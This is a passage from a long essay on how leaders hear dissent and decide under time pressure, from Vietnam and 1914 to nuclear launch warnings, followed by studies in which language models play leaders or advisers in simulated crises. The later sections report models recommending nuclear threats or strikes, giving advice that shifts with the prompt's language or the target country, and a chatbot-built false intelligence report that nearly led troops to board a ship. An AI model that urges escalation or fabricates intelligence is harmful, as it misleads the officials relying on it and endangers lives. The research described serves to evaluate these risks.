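George Ball, the under secretary of state and the department's second-ranking official, made a sincere and well-informed case to President Lyndon Johnson against widening the Vietnam War. In October 1964 Ball wrote a long memorandum that questioned the assumptions behind American policy and warned that each step would make the next harder to refuse. He gave it to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, who had all kept their posts after Kennedy's death. It did not reach Johnson until late February 1965, through an aide, after he had approved a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam.

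Vice President Hubert Humphrey also objected that February. He told Johnson in a memorandum that 1965 was the year of least political risk for leaving Vietnam, because they had just beaten the Republicans in a landslide. Johnson shut him out of deliberations on the war, which Jost and colleagues cite as an example of how leaders can control the advice they hear. Humphrey later regained Johnson's favour by defending the war in public.

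When Johnson excluded Humphrey, he shut out a critic who had addressed his fears about domestic politics. Johnson feared that the right would destroy his presidency if he lost Vietnam. Humphrey, an experienced politician, told him that the danger was smaller than he thought, whereas Ball wrote mainly about military prospects and America's standing abroad.

In July McNamara proposed more than doubling the 75,000 American troops in Vietnam. On the 21st Johnson asked his advisers whether anyone disagreed, and gave Ball the afternoon to make his case. Ball predicted a long war that the public would turn against. Johnson asked whether withdrawal would make the United States look like a paper tiger. Ball replied that it would look worse if the strongest country in the world could not defeat guerrillas. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy all argued against him. A week later Johnson announced an immediate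 increase to 125,000 troops, with more to follow. By 1969 more than half a million Americans were serving in Vietnam.

James Thomson, who had worked on Asia at the State Department and the White House, made the best-known criticism of this process in The Atlantic in 1968. He wrote that officials had "domesticated" Ball. They periodically invited him to speak, he felt he had done his duty, they felt they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued. On this view, Ball's dissent did harm by making the decision look more carefully considered than it was.

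The documents support much of the charge. On 17 July, four days before the afternoon meeting with Ball, McNamara's deputy cabled him that Johnson currently intended to approve the troops. Bundy had advised the president on 1 July to "listen hard to George Ball and then reject his proposal". Alexander George would have wanted Bundy to manage the debate neutrally, but Bundy had been urging Johnson since February to bomb the North. McNamara also had the Pentagon's staff and figures, while Ball wrote with little help because he feared leaks.

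Johnson also called Ball his devil's advocate. Ball explained in his memoirs that the label gave outsiders an innocent explanation for his opposition if they heard about it, and he resented later writers who took it literally. The label fooled few people at the State Department, where, according to Berndt and Holzer, his views were "the worst-kept secret". But Nemeth's experiments suggest that it could still have weakened his dissent in the Cabinet Room because Ball, like her first devil's advocate, believed his argument but others could treat him as playing a role.

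The charge goes too far if it means that Johnson never listened. His intention on 17 July was not yet an order, and he questioned Ball closely. He also refused to call up the reserves, invade the North or bomb as heavily as the Joint Chiefs wanted. Ball's warnings about China may have contributed to those limits, though Johnson did not need Ball to remind him of Korea. Silence would not obviously have been better. Humphrey had no part in the July debate, and his absence did not slow the decision. Ball probably made his colleagues more comfortable with escalating, but there is little reason to think his resignation would have stopped them.

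### When dissent has mattered

Johnson refused a similar request three years later. After the Tet offensive of early 1968, in which Communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam, the military asked for about 206,000 more troops. Clark Clifford, the new secretary of defense, led a review and asked the Joint Chiefs how many men would be enough and when the war would end. They could not tell him. Johnson sent only a small fraction of those troops, cut back the bombing and offered talks.

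Clifford had also opposed the build-up in July 1965, when he was a private lawyer and friend of President Johnson. In 1968 he was advising the same president, but he now ran the Pentagon and could use its staff to test the military's claims. This fits George's point about resources. But by then the war had gone badly, the public had turned against it and the dollar was under pressure, any of which might have changed Johnson's mind without Clifford.

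An earlier refusal over Vietnam has similar features. In 1954 Adm. Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured American air strikes to save a besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Gen. Matthew Ridgway, by then the head of the army, disagreed. His staff estimated that a ground war would take seven American divisions even if China stayed out. President Eisenhower did not intervene. Congressional leaders wanted allies to take part, and Britain refused. Eisenhower was already reluctant, and Ridgway's figures gave him a military reason to stay out.

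Llewellyn Thompson did something similar in October 1962, when he used his knowledge of Khrushchev to give Kennedy grounds for trying one more offer. In all three cases the dissenter had direct access to the president and expertise that the hawks could not easily dismiss. Each president also had a workable alternative: staying out, sending fewer troops or writing another letter. Ball had access to Johnson in 1965, but he was asking him to accept a defeat, and Johnson was not looking for a reason to do that.

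Timing matters too. Eisenhower had not committed American forces, whereas Johnson was already bombing North Vietnam when he first read Ball's memorandum. Lt. Gen. Leonard Perroots's memorandum on Able Archer came years too late to affect any decision during the exercise. Disagreement was fairly common in the presidential meetings that Jost and colleagues sampled. It has the best chance of changing a decision when someone with the staff and standing to check the case for force raises it with a leader who is still undecided.

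## How much does extra time help?

Extra time gives a dissent like George Ball's memorandum on Vietnam a chance to reach the leader before the decision. It also lets officials check reports, as Gen. J. Lawton Collins did in Korea in December 1950. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers used six days of secret debate to work out the blockade, which then gave Khrushchev time to offer terms.

Delay can also do harm. While Kennedy's advisers argued, Soviet crews made sixteen missiles operational. A secret can leak before the leader is ready to act, and supporters of an attack can use the time to win over their colleagues. An angry government may spend the time planning a war rather than calming down.

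### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary did not send Serbia an ultimatum until 23 July. By then much of Europe's sympathy for Austria had faded, but the government in Vienna had become more united. Germany had promised its support on 5 and 6 July. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, had opposed an attack at first but agreed to one by 14 July.

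Once the crisis spread, generals in several countries argued that waiting was too dangerous. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists and sent them to the front by rail, on timetables that military staffs had drawn up in advance. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia approved general mobilisation on 29 July, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II. His generals and foreign minister objected that mobilising only against Austria-Hungary would disrupt the timetable for a full mobilisation and leave Russia exposed to Germany. He gave way the next afternoon. The chief of staff, Gen. Nikolai Yanushkevich, had said that once he had the order he would smash his telephone so that nobody could call to cancel it again.

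Gen. Joseph Joffre warned the French government on 31 July 1914 that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for each day it delayed mobilising. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, starting by seizing the Belgian city of Liège within days. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm wrongly thought that Britain had offered to keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Gen. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the army's railway section, later published a book arguing that the army could have done it.

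Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that plans built for speed forced governments into a war they had not intended. Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that political leaders chose general mobilisation knowing that it would probably mean war. Fritz Fischer put more weight on Germany's ambitions. If he was right, a slower timetable would have mattered less.

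Trachtenberg's view fits the Russian case better, since Nicholas cancelled the order for most of a day. The German army had less flexibility, but largely because in 1913 its planners had stopped updating their plan for an eastern campaign. Still, the timetables gave generals in both countries a technical argument that civilians could not easily check. Gen. Curtis LeMay had a similar advantage in 1962, when he told Kennedy that the missiles in Cuba would disappear into the woods.

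### Do people take bigger risks when rushed?

Experiments do not show that time pressure reliably makes people more reckless. In *Tempus Fugit* (2013), Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann had participants choose between gambles with and without a tight time limit. Rushed participants took fewer risks when only losses were at stake, but the time limit made no difference when only gains were. Lisa Guo, Jennifer Trueblood and Adele Diederich found instead, in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* (2017), that rushed participants gambled more when the experimenters described the options as losses and less when they described the same options as gains.

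If Guo and her colleagues are right, a rushed leader who sees a crisis as a choice between losses will be more tempted to gamble on force. But both experiments involved small sums, decisions that took seconds and no adversary, so we can learn little from them about how a president with ten minutes or a cabinet with a week would decide.

In *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972), the political scientist Ole Holsti examined diplomatic documents from 1914 for the effects of time pressure. He reported that as the crisis deepened, leaders increasingly described their own choices as forced but believed that their adversaries were still free to choose. Time pressure may have narrowed their thinking, but they also had fewer options by the end of July. The better-supported argument for more time is that it lets people find and correct factual mistakes.

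### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

A missile attack would leave a leader the least time to deliberate. According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile from Russian territory would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. The president could try to launch American land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them in their silos, an option known as launch under attack.

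*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how satellites first detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told the NZ Herald that satellites would detect a North Korean launch within a minute. Warning crews have three minutes from the first sensor data to make a preliminary assessment, according to *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status* (Blair, 2007). If the threat looks real, an emergency conference connects the president with the secretary of defense and military leaders. An officer then has about 30 seconds to explain the attack, the possible responses and their consequences.

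Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, puts the warning briefing about 20 minutes before impact, and allows five to ten minutes at the end to send the order and launch the missiles. Together, these figures give a rough timeline for an attack from Russian territory:

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning crews give a first assessment |
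| 10 | Military leaders brief the president |
| 20–25 | Last chance to order a launch from the silos |
| 30 | Warheads arrive |

This leaves the president 10 to 15 minutes, though Ford thinks 10 is more likely. Blair says it is typically 12, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate less than 10. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best, because he allows more time for the other steps. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

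If a submarine-launched missile arrived after 15 minutes, the same steps would leave the president no time. A 1981 Pentagon report considered an even faster attack, in which Soviet submarines could hit American command systems three and a half minutes after their first missile left the water. The report concluded that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough", according to the National Security Archive (2019).

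The American warning system treats a warning as a real threat only after two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, confirm it. Crews sometimes need longer to resolve contradictory signals. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Blair writes that both times the crews took eight minutes instead of three to resolve the alarm, and their superiors immediately removed them from duty. The extra five minutes would have used up half of a president's ten minutes, but punishing crews for taking that time encourages the next crew to guess.

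*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, treats false alarms as a smaller concern. It notes that officials have caught every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision about using nuclear weapons. It considers an attempt to destroy the whole American arsenal the least likely reason for a quick decision. It argues that a president is more likely to make a serious mistake during a regional war, after an adversary has used a few nuclear weapons and the United States has hours or days to respond.

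### What Petrov could decide

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellite system, reported an American missile launch, then four more. The Soviet military had shot down the Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*). Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Oko's command centre. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, but he judged it a false alarm and reported it as one.

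Physics Today reports that he later explained that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a large barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which was more reliable but would have detected missiles only minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, but he could choose how to describe the signal to the people far above him who would decide whether to retaliate. According to the National Security Archive, he told the BBC that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it".

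No one can be sure what such a report would have led to. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) describes the core Soviet strategy as retaliating only after absorbing an attack. If so, Petrov's superiors would probably have waited, and the radars would have shown them that nothing was coming. But Blair has argued that launching on warning became central to Soviet plans as the warning systems improved. Ford dates the first Soviet test launch on warning to 1982 but the full satellite network to 1987, so in 1983 the Soviet Union was only partly equipped to launch on warning. The claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is therefore doubtful. He did keep a false report of an attack from the leaders of a country that had thousands of warheads on alert at its peak (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

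Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning would not have applied to every false alarm. The National Security Archive describes an American false alarm that showed 2,200 Soviet missiles. Crews prepared bombers for launch before satellites and radar showed that there was no attack. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did could have taken the large number as evidence that the attack was real. A second, independent sensor is a better safeguard than an officer's judgement about what an attack should look like, but it helps only if someone waits for its data.

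### A direct line to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October took more than eight hours to reach Washington in full. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline and opened it that August. It carried typed messages instead of speech, so each side could translate them carefully and think before replying.

Leaders first used the Washington–Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate. Without this message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved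 the American fleet closer to Syria.

One objection to a hotline is that an attacker can use it to stall or mislead a leader who ought to be responding. Allies may also fear that the two powers will settle matters without them. These are reasons to treat messages cautiously, but a government can also lie without a hotline. A hotline is much more useful in a crisis that lasts days than in one that lasts 30 minutes, when there may be time for only one exchange.

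### Forces that can wait

A president loses less by waiting if the United States can still retaliate after an attack. Submarines on patrol already provide much of this ability to retaliate because an enemy cannot easily find them. Chambers and colleagues say the Obama administration considered mobile land-based missiles as another way to gain decision time, but decided to replace the existing missiles in their silos.

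They also suggest preparing to send more submarines to sea and put bombers on higher alert in a crisis. Doing so could give the president more time, but it would itself be an escalation, and an adversary might mistake it for preparation to attack. Another argument against making both sides' forces secure comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who suggested in the 1960s that countries confident of avoiding an all-out nuclear war might be more willing to fight smaller ones. It would be better to deter smaller wars by other means than to leave nuclear forces vulnerable.

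Blair wants to lower alert levels so that nobody can launch weapons within minutes. In 2007 he estimated that the United States and Russia each kept about a third of their strategic weapons ready for immediate launch. American missile crews needed one or two minutes to carry out an order, and submarine crews about twelve. If technicians first had to reinstall a part or refit a warhead, a false alarm could not lead to a launch before someone discovered the mistake.

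The strongest objection to lowering alert levels is that both sides might race to make their weapons ready again in a crisis. The Obama administration concluded in its 2010 nuclear review that an adversary would have an incentive to attack before the United States had finished doing so. Supporters of lower alert levels cite 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union took thousands of weapons off alert. But Ford points out that most of these were weapons they no longer needed, and that both countries kept other missiles ready.

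Gen. Joseph Ralston, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, raised a different problem. Even if the weapons take longer to launch, a president may feel pressure to give the order quickly, because the attack could kill the president or cut communications with the forces. Ford therefore favours protecting command systems and using missile defences, so that a president can risk waiting. However, a rival may build more weapons to overcome those defences.

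### Deciding after an attack

The United States could also keep its missiles ready but make it policy to decide on a launch only after an attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reports that American officials have often argued for this policy because it leaves more time to analyse the situation. According to a 1978 Pentagon study, a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Planners nevertheless added a launch-under-attack option to the war plan in October 1979. William Odom, a White House staff officer, thought the option should be cancelled because the warning systems were not good enough and many of the targets would be empty Soviet silos.

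Supporters of keeping the option to launch on warning care more about what an enemy believes than about what a president would do. If Soviet leaders thought American missiles might be launched before Soviet warheads arrived, they would have less reason to attack the silos. Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear planning therefore said the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but would leave Moscow uncertain about whether it would. Chambers and colleagues also oppose giving up the option because they think this would weaken deterrence and worry allies.

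Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, proposes that the American and Russian presidents jointly give up launching on warning and stop holding exercises that practice it. Neither could verify the other's promise, and either could break it within minutes. This limits how much the agreement would reassure anyone, but it also weakens the argument that the agreement would undermine deterrence, since an attacker could not count on the other side keeping its promise.

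A policy of waiting is probably the best of these options for preventing a launch on a false alarm, provided the president expects to be able to give orders after an attack. Faster warning, with or without AI, would help less. Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the missile's flight time sets the limit. They recommend that the president's senior advisers practise these decisions every year, since most people likely to be on the emergency call have very little experience with the procedure.

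## Do language models recommend escalation in simulated crises?

A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning has no time to read rival papers, and even a cabinet with a week may want options faster than its staff can write them. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft options in seconds. Researchers have tested what these models choose in invented crises, and the results differ widely. In one set of 21 games, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 20. In a test made up of single questions, eight models chose nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers.

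### How the tests work

Researchers describe a crisis to a model and tell it to act as a state's leader or the leader's adviser. The model usually has to pick from a fixed list of actions, the most severe being nuclear war, and give its reasons. Some tests consist of a single question, while others run for many turns with another model playing the adversary. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers repeat the test and count how often it chooses each action.

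In early 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that all five models they tested escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) found in *Human vs. Machine* that models could be more aggressive than human experts in the same game. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both studies, said of her team's experiments that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", according to The Decoder. The models in those experiments are now long out of date.

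### Twenty games out of 21

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games covered seven scenarios and lasted 329 turns in total. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

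On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The action did not have to match the announcement. At nuclear levels, the software sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and notified only the model that had made the choice.

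In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or exceeded the level of limited nuclear use. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The 95% may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited strike on Payne's scale and so appears to count towards the total. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a simulated accident.

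No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 7% of choices. The models could not have made a deal like Kennedy's over the missiles in Turkey, because the list had no option to trade one concession for another.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. A model that looks cautious in an untimed test may therefore behave differently in a crisis. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

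The rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side with the more extreme action generally gained territory, so a model that made a concession would normally lose ground, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, Payne told both models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Twenty-one games are also too few to show reliably how the models differ.

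### Single questions about nuclear crises

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models on scenarios rather than in a game they could win. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five courses to a named country: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

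The team varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts and ran each one five times on each of eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9% of answers, but also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

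The models were often inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who asks once would not see the inconsistency, and one who asks several times could pick the answer that suits a decision already made.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. Many answers for China, for example, cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

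Newer models may show similar differences. In an informal test on a personal blog, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but struck in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test was small, but it shows that a result for one model may not hold for another, even one from the same company.

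The main weakness of Jensen and colleagues' benchmark is that it has no human answers for comparison, so we cannot tell whether 8% or 23% is high. The models also could not recommend consulting allies, negotiating in private or asking for more information, all of which Kennedy's advisers discussed. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time.

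### The same question in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a starker choice and varied the language of the prompt. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. In the earlier rounds, which Touchent had scripted, Alpha had armed its nuclear weapons. Beta had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Alpha was losing in one scenario, level in another and already certain to win in the third. Each model faced each scenario 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

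The table shows how often five of the models recommended a nuclear launch in English and then in Japanese:

| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

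The other four (Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched in at least 79% of runs in both languages, whatever the scenario. Other languages did not always make models more cautious. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run, but in only about half of the English ones.

Touchent also told Claude Sonnet which language to use for its analysis. When the prompt was in English and Alpha was already winning, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs if it wrote its analysis in English, but in only 37% if it wrote in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that the model learned this in training. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check what text the models learned from. Telling Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40%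 to 93%, an effect few users would expect from such a routine instruction.

Launching was always the winning move in this game. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians. One of the reasons GPT-5.2 gave for launching in a Japanese run was that the game had no penalty for it. Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A Claude model translated the prompts, so differences in wording could explain some of the results. They probably don't explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because the prompt was in English both times.

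### Do the models escalate, or do the games make them?

All three studies included GPT-5.2. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game, reached the level of nuclear use in 17% or 100% of Payne's games, depending on the deadline, and recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. The studies count different things, but their results differ too much for GPT-5.2 to have one fixed tendency to escalate, so the set-up must matter a great deal.

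League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that whether models escalate depends on their goals. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

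Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about how crises calm down. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing only whether the model has a set goal and whether it picks from a list.

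If League and Dawson are right, these experiments may show how well a model plays a ruthless leader and not what it would advise a real one. But people who use models for advice also give them goals and ask leading questions. In 1962, an officer on the Pentagon team studying a possible air strike on Cuba would probably have asked a language model how to carry out the strike rather than whether to carry it out.

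Leading questions appear to change some models' answers. Jensen and colleagues tested some prompts with added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models and did not change significantly for the others. This effect is much smaller than the differences between the studies, so leading questions alone probably would not produce results like Payne's.

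The objection is therefore a strong reason not to read the 95% figure as a forecast, but the games still show how some models respond when a user or a set of rules pushes them towards force. They are least realistic when they reward escalation automatically or rule out retaliation, although an overconfident official could describe a real crisis to a model in much the same way. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) similarly accepts such games as stress tests of AI advisers, but not as a basis for policy or crisis response without an auditable case that they are safe for that use.

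### Prompts that lower escalation

If wording can make a model more likely to choose force, it may also make it less likely to. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested changes that a user with no technical training could make. In their version of Rivera's game, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model with little safety training, played all eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Action scores ranged from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times.

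They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They also tried three additions to the prompt, each about 50 words or fewer. One summarised research on escalation. In the other two, they asked the model to write private notes before acting, in one case on balancing its goals against the risk of provoking an adversary, and in the other on ways to de-escalate.

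| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | not given | 8% |
| Notes on goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The model took no nuclear actions when it had to write notes on de-escalation. It still escalated over the 14 days, but by the last day its escalation score was about 40% lower than without the notes. Giving the model information about escalation helped much less than making it write about how to avoid escalation.

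Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten runs per version on one small model are weak support for this, although they chose that model because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Lowering the temperature may not reduce escalation in every model. It makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is cautious. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

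The study did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals. A model told to think about de-escalation might advise it even when an adversary is exploiting restraint, and a leader who did not know about the instruction could mistake its advice for an independent judgement. The person who writes the prompt influences the advice, much as a president's staff do when they decide which options to put on paper.

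### Models and human experts

Payne, Jensen and colleagues, Touchent, and Elbaum and Panter did not give their tasks to people. The best direct comparison between people and models is still the 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, and divided them into 48 teams to advise a president on a clash between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, which had no nuclear options.

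GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more aggressive than the experts on only some actions. They were more likely to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon choose targets.

The models were poor at imitating disagreement. When Lamparth and colleagues had a model write out a team's discussion, the members stayed in what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing all the members as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the team's decisions. An official who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among advisers would have got something much less useful than the arguments in ExComm. Newer models may do better, but the more recent studies did not test this.

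In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) also simulated a Taiwan crisis with a human committee and GPT-4 side by side. Because there was only one human committee, it is hard to tell which of its behavior was typical of humans and which was particular to that group.

### When a person makes the decision

All these studies ended with the model's choice. None tested whether a model's recommendation changes what a person decides, which matters more to a leader who wants to be able to refuse hawkish advice. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes NATO defence attachés playing through a simulated Arctic crisis, but with an AI as their opponent rather than their adviser.

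Outside crises, advice from a model does not always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to discuss a decision with a chatbot, discuss it with another participant, or have no discussion. People rated the chatbot's advice more highly than the other participant's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did.

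The closest test in a simulated nuclear crisis is Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, which studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The 113 participants worked through five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some also saw what they thought was an AI's assessment. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly reassuring, but the supposed AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

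Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI. The groups were small, so the difference is fewer than ten people. Most participants had no relevant expertise. Tao had written the AI's assessments in advance, so the experiment tested trust in the AI label more than the advice of a real model. No group received the same warning from a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive.

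Tao gave another group an AI that had made an obvious mistake in one of the earlier crises, rating a low-risk situation as very dangerous. In that group, 9.1% launched, almost the same share as among people with no AI.

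## How has AI changed what reaches commanders in practice?

In Tao's simulated crises, people launched a nuclear strike more often after a false warning from what they thought was a reliable AI. Similar questions arose twice in 2026, during the war the United States began against Iran on 28 February. On the first day, American missiles hit a school, and Pentagon investigators reportedly named overreliance on AI as one of the causes. Later that spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had written with a chatbot. These errors were in the information that alerts commanders to a decision, a stage before anyone advises them on it. The public accounts do not mention an adviser urging a leader to widen the war.

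### The Chinese ship

CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four anonymous sources. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and commanders began preparing to intercept it. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

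The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the fullest retelling of CNN's account, the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was carrying.

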